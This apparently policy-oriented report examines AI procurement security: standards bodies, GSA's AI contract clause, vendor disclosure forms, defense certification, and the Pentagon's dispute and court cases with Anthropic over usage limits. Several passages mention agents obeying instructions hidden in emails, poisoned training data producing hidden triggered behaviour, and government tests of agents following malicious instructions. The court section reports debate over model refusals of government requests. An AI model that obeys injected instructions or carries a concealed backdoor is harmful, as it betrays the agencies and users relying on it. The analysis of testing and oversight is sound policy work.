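ETSI, a European standards body, announced its standard EN 304 223 in January 2026. It grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the British government had published a year earlier, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Some provisions are easy to check, such as the requirement that developers publish cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model components they pass to others, so that a recipient can detect whether anyone has altered a file. Others leave more to judgment. Developers must test a system's security before release, but the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a buyer that wants one has to write it into the contract.

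IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineers' association, covers how officials buy AI systems rather than the systems themselves. It sets out steps for defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the proposed system, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. This could help the cities that bought AI without asking how well it worked. But an agency could follow every step and still choose an insecure system if its tests were too easy.

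In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" to its main catalog of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalog and adjusts them for a particular use, such as running AI agents or developing a model. Overlays would suit contracts well because federal agencies already have auditors who inspect these controls. They would be less useful for prompt injection, where a supplier can have every listed control in place and still be compromised by a new attack. In December 2025 NIST also released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI.

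### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, shows which practices a large civilian buyer chose to require. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It published the second in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) on June 17 and accepted comments until August 3. The final text took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", an approved departure from GSA's regular procurement rules.

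| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control terms need not flow down for fully open models and open-source components |
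| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI" principles | Supplier must "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies covered | Anyone that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four kinds of company, each with its own terms | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
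| Supplier's share of the cost of removing a system | "Reasonable" costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

The June draft of GSA's clause could have covered a consultant who used a chatbot internally to prepare a report for an agency, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final clause generally leaves out suppliers' internal use. But it covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The June draft had exempted models inside ordinary word processors, as the budget office's rules do. GSA can therefore now set conditions on software that millions of private customers also use, although a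 supplier could meet many of those conditions with a separate government edition.

### Rules for government data

Most of the clause is about protecting the agency's data. The March draft barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve models beyond the contract's needs, or to guide their marketing and sales. Suppliers had to keep the data separate from other customers' data, log each time a person viewed it, delete it when the contract ended, and certify the deletion in writing. Pullin and colleagues found these duties largely unchanged in June. The final clause lets hosting, maintenance and security companies see the data only as far as their work requires, as Will reported.

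The hardest boundary to draw was between an agency's data and a supplier's records of how the agency uses the product. Tillipman distinguished operational records that a supplier needs, such as how often its system crashes, from "data dust", the traces that reveal what officials are working on. If antitrust lawyers send a model 400 questions about one industry in a week, the supplier could guess that an investigation is coming without reading a single answer. It could also use similar patterns to prepare its next bid. The March draft mentioned "government usage context" without defining it. At a listening session in July, Tillipman proposed asking whether information comes from government use and reveals how the government operates, even if no single record does. The final clause uses a very similar definition.

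Violations can still be hard to find under a clearer definition. An auditor can check whether the supplier's sales staff have access to usage records, but not whether an engineer told them about a usage pattern in conversation.

### Deadlines, testing and suspension

The clause gives a supplier 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of its terms, and seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safeguards or makes its answers less accurate. The two drafts also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting confirmed or suspected security incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, with daily updates until the supplier resolved them.

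For example, if an engineer at the supplier copies an agency's prompts into a training set, the supplier has violated the clause and the 72-hour deadline applies. If an update makes the supplier's agent more likely to obey instructions hidden in emails, the seven-day deadline may apply. In both cases, the supplier makes the first judgment about what is "material". An agency can check for the second problem more easily, by running the same tests before and after each update. The March draft would have helped because it called for suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days of access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

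All three versions of the clause let GSA run its own automated tests. The March version let it test at any time and keep its methods and data secret. Tillipman objected that a supplier might suffer serious consequences without learning why, and suggested stated criteria and a process for fixing failures instead of full disclosure. The June draft partly addressed this. It required the government to give written notice, explain the basis for its finding and let the supplier fix the problem before ending a contract over the neutrality rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The trade group ACT (2026) still asked for a defined period for fixing the problem.

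The government can now suspend use of a model at any time. Suspension is faster than ending a contract, and it suits cases where officials suspect a hidden flaw but cannot yet prove it. The threat to suspend is much less credible if the agency relies on one supplier, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The right to test helps only agencies that have testers or can borrow CAISI's.

### "Any lawful purpose" and "unbiased AI"

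The March draft gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, although the supplier did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. The Pentagon was seeking similar freedom in its own contracts. Tillipman pointed out that suppliers often add refusals because they do not trust a model's answers on subjects such as medicine or law. Removing these refusals might break the draft's separate requirement for truthful answers, but keeping them might break the ban on refusals.

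GSA removed both provisions in June and limited the license to the purposes and scope of each contract. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower license (PSC 2026).

GSA tightened the neutrality rules in its June draft, then loosened them in the final clause. The June draft no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, but it required suppliers to "ensure" neutrality, where reasonable commercial efforts had previously been enough. The final clause drops most of the "unbiased AI" language, and Tillipman's reaction to the removal was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). GSA could not drop the subject entirely, because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow the unbiased AI principles. Suppliers must still provide related documents on request, and the government may still test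 for "unsolicited ideological content".

Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supports testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the final version a better balance but warned that an administration could still use it to pressure suppliers. An agency can check accuracy by comparing answers with known facts, but it has no comparable way to check for ideological content, so one official could accept an answer that a later official would reject.

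### Who answers for someone else's model

Tillipman gave the example of a small company that sells a document-analysis tool built on Claude. Under the March draft, that company would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance, which it could neither inspect nor control. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that makes false claims for government money can owe three times the damages, and whistleblowers can bring cases. Tillipman expected whistleblowers to sue the small company that held the contract, since it would be the easiest target.

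The June draft set separate terms for companies that develop, operate, integrate or deliver a model. Suppliers complained that this still put duties on the wrong companies. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) described objections from both ends of the supply chain. Nvidia argued that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never receive government data and has no way to comply with the terms. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC considered the terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, and ACT wanted to exempt open-model developers that do not host services.

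In the final clause, GSA largely adopted Nvidia's view that "obligations should follow the data". The clause's terms flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its best efforts to vet those subcontractors.

This arrangement works well for keeping data confidential but less well for finding a tampered model. Suppose someone poisons a model's training data, the developer publishes the model, and a contractor downloads it and runs it for an agency. The developer never touches the agency's data, so no contract terms flow down to it, even though the fault arose in its training data. The contractor would have to find the hidden behavior by testing, which is hard without knowing what triggers it.

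GSA's treatment of open models partly reflects this difficulty. Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for "fully open" models, which come with their architecture, weights, code and training data. This exception does not cover "open-weight" models, which come with their weights but not their training data or code. The distinction makes sense for security, because outsiders can look for poisoned documents only if they have the training data. But access to the data does not mean that anyone has checked it, and some training sets are too large for people to read. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a July letter that closed models have their own risks, since they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

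The clause does much less to protect the models themselves. The March draft mentions model weights only to clarify that suppliers need not alter them, and it does not mention prompt injection. In June GSA added that suppliers do not have to disclose their weights or source code. That is reasonable, but an inspector can check how a developer guards its weights without seeing them. Data rules are also among the easiest for suppliers to apply only to a government edition of their product, so the clause will probably do little for other customers' security.

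According to the Wiley alert, suppliers show compliance mainly through flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks. Most of this evidence is paperwork, with the government's right to test as the main exception.

### European, British and defense terms

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025, apply according to the system's risk rather than the data it handles. They have one version for systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and a lighter version for others. The high-risk version covers risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and lets the buyer audit the supplier. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses. A city buying software to sort benefit claims would get broader protection from them than from GSA's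 clause, but it would still have to decide what level of accuracy or resistance to attack is good enough.

British guidance leaves more to the buyer. The government's 2020 guidelines advise officials to assemble a team with varied skills, examine the data early and avoid depending on one supplier. A procurement notice from February 2025 deals mainly with suppliers' use of AI, such as to write bids. Britain's more specific security advice is in the code of practice that became the ETSI standard. Buyers can require that standard in a contract but do not have to.

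The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, goes further on protecting models. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that develop or host AI for it. The framework must address theft, insider threats and supply chain tampering, and the law covers model weights as well as finished systems. Congress asked for a progress report by June 16, 2026. The law itself binds only officials, and suppliers will have duties only once the Pentagon puts the framework into its procurement rules and contracts.

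### What vendors disclose when a city asks

The San José coalition's AI FactSheet, a form with 23 questions, asks vendors open questions, and nobody checks the answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Two researchers separately scored each FactSheet with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, then settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant minimal disclosure, 2 partial and 3 substantive. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 scored 1, 10 scored 2 and 7 scored 3. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", without describing them.

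Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor that did give numbers reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can do little with that figure without knowing the test questions. If the vendor tested a benefits chatbot mostly on office opening hours, its accuracy on eligibility could be far lower. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products or repeat the tests.

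The interviews help explain the gaps. Some vendors saw the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. Others feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records laws. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data its developer had used. GSA's March draft offered to keep vendors' documents confidential. Such a promise might get more information from vendors worried about competitors, but not from those that don't have it.

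The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true or whether their products were secure. A dishonest vendor could score 3 by inventing details, while a vendor with an excellent product could score 1. The sample covers only vendors that dealt with the coalition, and they were probably more cooperative than the market as a whole. The researchers took part in coalition meetings, which gave them useful access but also ties to the organization they were studying.

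Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone. They found the forms more useful for starting a conversation with vendors than for certification. For example, if a vendor writes that people review the model's output for bias, an agency can ask who does it, how often and what they have found. They recommend adding audits, trials and tests, because vendors often have an incentive to use the forms to promote their products.

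### From self-assessment to outside assessors in defense

The Pentagon has more experience with the weaknesses of self-reporting. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 NIST security requirements, but the department mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. The department later had contractors calculate and submit a score, which starts at 110 and falls with each unmet requirement, to a minimum of −203.

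MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The score a company reports can therefore be far from what an outsider finds, though one case does not show how common such errors are.

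The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, or CMMC, now adds outside checks. The table gives the Defense Department's estimates from its 2024 rule.

| Level and method | Requirements | Companies | Cost for a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | 15 | 139,201 | $5,977 a year |
| Level 2, self-assessment | 110 | 4,000 | $37,196 every three years |
| Level 2, outside assessment | 110 | 76,598 | $104,670 every three years |

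Another 1,487 companies would need a Level 3 assessment, which the government conducts. An outside assessment costs a small company nearly three times as much as assessing itself against the same requirements. These figures leave out the cost of the security measures, on the grounds that contractors were already required to have them. If a company's only defense work were a $1 million contract with a 10 percent profit margin, the assessment would take the entire profit. A company with several contracts could spread the cost across them, since one certificate can cover them all.

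Assessing 76,598 companies every three years requires about 25,500 assessments a year, or roughly 100 every working day, so the department planned to phase the program in. It started with self-assessments in November 2025 and scheduled the wider use of outside assessments for November 10, 2026. A company with a score of 88 can receive a conditional certificate if the rules allow it to fix its remaining gaps later. It then has 180 days to fix them.

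CMMC is a good model for checking how a company protects its offices and networks, but it would miss much of what matters for AI security. Assessors look at the systems that hold the government's information, which may not include the computers where a developer keeps its weights. The program also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. Section 1513 could close some of these gaps, since Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing programs such as CMMC where it can.

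### How much paperwork testing can replace

Critics have good evidence that contracts reward paperwork. Vendors filled in FactSheets without giving results, and a contractor could report a score of 104 when an outsider found −142. Manufacturers wrote documents for Orange Book evaluators, yet their products resisted attack no better than others. A supplier can meet a demand for documents most cheaply by just writing them, and a large company with a compliance department can do that better than a small one with a safer product.

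Supporters of government testing reply that an institute such as CAISI can find out how a model behaves without relying on the developer's account. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models in the comparison. CAISI is a US government office and has an interest in a result that favors American models, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. But it ran the same attacks on several products, which gives buyers a comparison that they need and that no FactSheet provided.

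A buyer can largely rely on testing, rather than a supplier's assurances, to judge an AI system's accuracy, resistance to prompt injection and willingness to help with dangerous requests. Testing cannot show whether the supplier deleted an agency's files, kept model weights on a separate network or reported a break-in. These things happen inside the company, so the buyer needs logs and inspections to check them. Testers also need some documents, because to attack an agent properly they have to know which tools it can use and what information it can reach.

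Institutes also have limited staff, so they should test models centrally and leave product testing to agencies. Suppose agencies use 200 products built on five models, and each model changes six times a year. Testing every product after every change would take 1,200 full evaluations a year, while testing each version of each model would take 30. Agencies would still need a shorter test of each product, because a well-defended model can become unsafe when a product gives it unlimited access to a payment system.

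Spot checks could make the remaining attestations more reliable. If a supplier saves $50,000 by making a false statement and has a one in ten chance of being caught by a test, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 before honesty is cheaper. Doubling the number of tests would halve that figure. The contract also has to require statements that a test could disprove, such as "fewer than 1 percent of these attacks succeed in 300 attempts," rather than statements like "we take prompt injection seriously."

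## What happens when the buyer wants fewer restrictions?

Contracts, tests and inspections raise standards only if the government wants its suppliers to be careful. Newman assumes this in the spending recommendation. In early 2026, however, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop limits on how the military could use their models, which led to two lawsuits. The White House budget office also withdrew a software-security rule that agencies had spent years putting in place, with little public argument.

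### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, one of the four worth up to $200 million each, left the company's limits on military use in place. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Pentagon had accepted this arrangement and had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

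That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, regardless of the supplier's own policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in a strategy memo that gave officials 180 days, until about July 8, to put any-lawful-use language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Tillipman points out that the memo also directed them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording could cover refusals built into a model as well as limits written into a contract.

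The memo also weakened the Pentagon's own checks. The commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* explains that the memo treated security authorizations, testing and contracting procedures as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. A security authorization is the approval a system needs before it runs on military networks, so waiving one could leave the system easier to attack. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was losing purchasing staff to retirements, buyouts and layoffs, so fewer people could judge which waivers were safe.

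Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, an objection that better models might one day remove. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, a US agency can lawfully buy location records from a data broker. Analysts could use them to follow a few hundred people, but an AI system could combine them with other records to follow millions. A contract term that allows any lawful use would not prevent this if each step is lawful.

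### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, the Pentagon might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defense needs. The Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

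On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here."

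A supply-chain risk is usually something like a router with a hidden backdoor. Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictions gave it a veto over military operations, and that a hostile supplier could disable its model or change how it behaved. The Pentagon thus described a safeguard against harm done with AI as a threat to the security of the military's own systems. A government that can classify safeguards as security threats can use security rules to remove them.

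### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The agreement allowed any lawful use but referred to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. By March 2, Altman had announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

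Tillipman identifies two weaknesses in the amendment. The reference to applicable laws lets the government decide what those laws allow, and the word "intentionally" may not cover surveillance that happens as a by-product. If an analyst asked the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer included detailed profiles of 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to watch them.

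OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. It says it runs its models only in the cloud and can use its own software to detect and block forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do with Claude on military systems. Unlike a contract claim, this could stop a misuse before it happens. But the published terms do not settle what happens if OpenAI's software blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

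### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Federal court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from a 2010 defense bill | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
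| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

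In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, is not an adversary. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that Congress and Pentagon regulations required. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures would not work but did not discuss any, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

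The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military was running it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned future version. The district court responded that many defense suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it.

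Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. Katsas raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh that risk against others.

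The majority has a point that a refusal can harm a commander who relies on the software, even if the supplier intends no sabotage. But the evidence of past refusals is less alarming than it sounds. In one case the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The unpredictability of AI is also a weak reason for singling out one company. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That description fits every leading model, including those the Pentagon chose instead.

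The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the same hearing, according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. Outside critics have focused on how the majority read the 2018 law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

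The two rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded from government purchasing. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, so a civilian agency can buy Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, even when a contractor would supply it. Some companies may go further than they have to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

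Both cases may still be open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, updated in mid-November, lists the case as ongoing and records no settlement. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since full appeals courts rarely grant rehearings. The government had also appealed an earlier order by Lin, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

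### Who should decide what the military may do

The argument for the Pentagon starts with democracy. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they cannot remove the head of a software company. It also has a practical side. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If missiles were already in the air, an officer could hardly wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. (Thayer filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.)

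The argument for letting suppliers keep restrictions is that the company that trained a model has seen where it fails, and a lawful order to use the model does not make it more accurate. A parachute maker can refuse to certify its product for loads that would tear it, even if the army may lawfully drop them. A refusal also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

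Both sides therefore accept more of each other's case than their public dispute suggested. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Thayer agrees that a company may refuse a deal. They disagree about whether the government may also punish a company for refusing. The democratic argument justifies buying from another supplier, but it gives much less support to an order that would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude on its airliners.

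The answer becomes harder if every leading developer refuses the same use, because the Pentagon could not switch to another one and a few companies would in effect be setting military policy. If no developer refuses, the only limits are the law and the Pentagon's own rules, which it interprets itself.

### Whether punishment deters other companies

A supply-chain label can deter a company even if the government rarely uses it. Suppose a developer makes $20 million a year in profit from defense contracts and thinks that insisting on a limit carries a 5 percent chance of a label that would cost it $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, more than two years of that profit. The developer would do better to drop the limit or stay out of defense work. If careful companies stay out, the Pentagon has to choose from the rest, and its purchases can no longer influence the companies that left.

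Contractors' trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without findings or a hearing. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argued that the September ruling broadened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors more uncertain. These groups represent companies that want fewer penalties, but their fear is reasonable given that the president has announced a penalty on social media.

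There is less evidence that other developers changed their terms because of the dispute. OpenAI, the clearest case, made its terms stricter after employees and customers objected. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, which suggests that they had accepted the Pentagon's position before the punishment. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want."

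Companies had also begun to loosen their rules earlier. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. A permissive contract signed after February 2026 might just continue that trend. Researchers could compare usage policies before and after the designation, separating developers that sell to the military from those that don't, but this would miss companies that wanted a limit and decided not to ask for it.

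Not every government buyer adopted the Pentagon's position. GSA removed a similar license for any lawful purpose from its civilian AI clause in June, after public comment.

### A software rule that disappeared quietly

Requirements can also weaken when a buyer stops asking for them. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that as many as 18,000 customers had installed. President Biden responded with an executive order on cybersecurity in 2021. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices.

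The government then took until March 2024 to finish the form. A company's chief executive or a delegate used it to declare that the company protected the computers it used to build its software, kept track of where its code came from and checked for known weaknesses. A company that could not truthfully sign could submit a plan for closing the gaps or bring in an approved outside assessor. The deadline for ordinary software was September 2024.

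In January 2025, Biden ordered officials to start asking for evidence and checking it. Trump canceled those steps in June. On January 23, 2026, the budget office withdrew the requirement, arguing that it was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs. By then the rule was more than three years old but had covered all the intended software for only about 16 months.

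The budget office's complaint had some merit, as the Pentagon's experience with self-reported scores showed. But the government withdrew the rule when it was about to add checks, so it never found out whether a stronger version would have worked. The withdrawal also penalized companies that had believed the government and invested early, and they may be slower to invest next time.

To comply, companies had to review how they built software, document their controls and make a senior person responsible for the signature. Many also produced inventories of their products' components, which some agencies wanted to see. Little is known about how much of this survived, because companies rarely announce that they have stopped an internal check. Some parts should last longer than others, because moving a build system back off a separate, monitored network would cost money, while ending an annual legal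 review would save money immediately.

Other rules give companies reasons to keep the rest. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to keep component inventories and handle security flaws properly. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. An American company that sells the same software in Europe would gain little by dropping its inventory now. But if it keeps the inventory, European law may be a bigger reason than the American rule. A fair test of the American rule would check whether companies that attested but do not sell in Europe still keep inventories a few years after the withdrawal.

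### What would make a requirement last

Every way of protecting a purchasing requirement from the next administration also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

| Basis of the requirement | What it takes to undo it | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| A memo or department policy | Another memo | Very little |
| A statute | A vote in Congress, or officials who fail to enforce it | A bad definition stays until Congress acts |
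| An independent standard | The government can stop requiring the standard but cannot abolish it | A buyer has to wait for the standards body to fix a mistake |
| Several buyers with the same terms | Enough of them have to leave | Each buyer needs the others' agreement to change the terms |

The California case shows why a statute is stronger than a memo. Lin could hold Hegseth to specific steps because Congress had written them down. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that broad wording can give officials almost as much freedom as no statute. Congress would have to define what it wanted to forbid, which is difficult when the technology keeps changing. A ban on weapons that fire without human approval, for instance, could outlaw defenses that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react.

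Independent standards work better for securing AI systems than for limiting their use. When the budget office withdrew the attestation, NIST's guidance on secure software development remained, and any bank or state government could still ask suppliers to follow it. Because NIST is a government agency, one administration could influence it more easily than a body such as ETSI. But no standards body has the authority to decide whether an army may use autonomous weapons, and a government would be unlikely to accept such a decision from one.

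A supplier can keep a security practice after one buyer stops requiring it if the revenue from other buyers still covers the cost. Suppose the practice costs 8 a year to maintain and brings in 6 from the federal government, 5 from state governments and 4 from banks. If the federal government drops the requirement, the other buyers still provide 9, so the supplier keeps the practice. This depends on the buyers deciding separately. If the states copy the federal government, only the 4 from banks remains, and the supplier would probably stop.

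Other buyers are less help in limiting military use, because a bank has no say in what an army does with the same model. Congress is better placed to set those limits, and an any-lawful-use term would make its job easier. If Congress made it illegal to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, no contract with that term would permit it, even if the company had never asked for a limit.

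## Can countries buy to the same security standard?

A purchasing requirement is harder to drop when several countries share it. Newman recommended early international coordination on AI security and, separately, using government purchasing to set standards. Governments could do both by agreeing on a security standard for AI and each requiring it in their own contracts. If they also accepted each other's certificates, an arrangement called mutual recognition, a supplier could pass one assessment and sell to all of them.

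Countries that ask for the same thing would gain bargaining power, as cities do, and suppliers would save money. If an assessment costs $400,000 and five countries each require their own, a supplier pays $2 million, compared with $400,000 under mutual recognition. The saving would matter little to a large developer, but without it a small company might sell in only one country. The main drawback is that a mistake in the standard or a careless laboratory in one country puts every buyer at risk.

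### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement already pushes its members toward common standards. According to the text in Officiële Bekendmakingen, officials must, "where appropriate", base technical specifications on international standards, if any exist, and describe the performance they want rather than a particular design. They also may not use specifications or testing procedures that create unnecessary obstacles to trade, whether intentionally or not. A government could therefore break the rule by demanding a test that only its own laboratories can perform.

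Officials are also not allowed to take advice on a specification from someone with a commercial interest in the purchase if that would prevent competition. AI developers know the most about securing AI models, but one of them is likely to win the contract, so governments have good reason to write the requirement through an open standards body instead.

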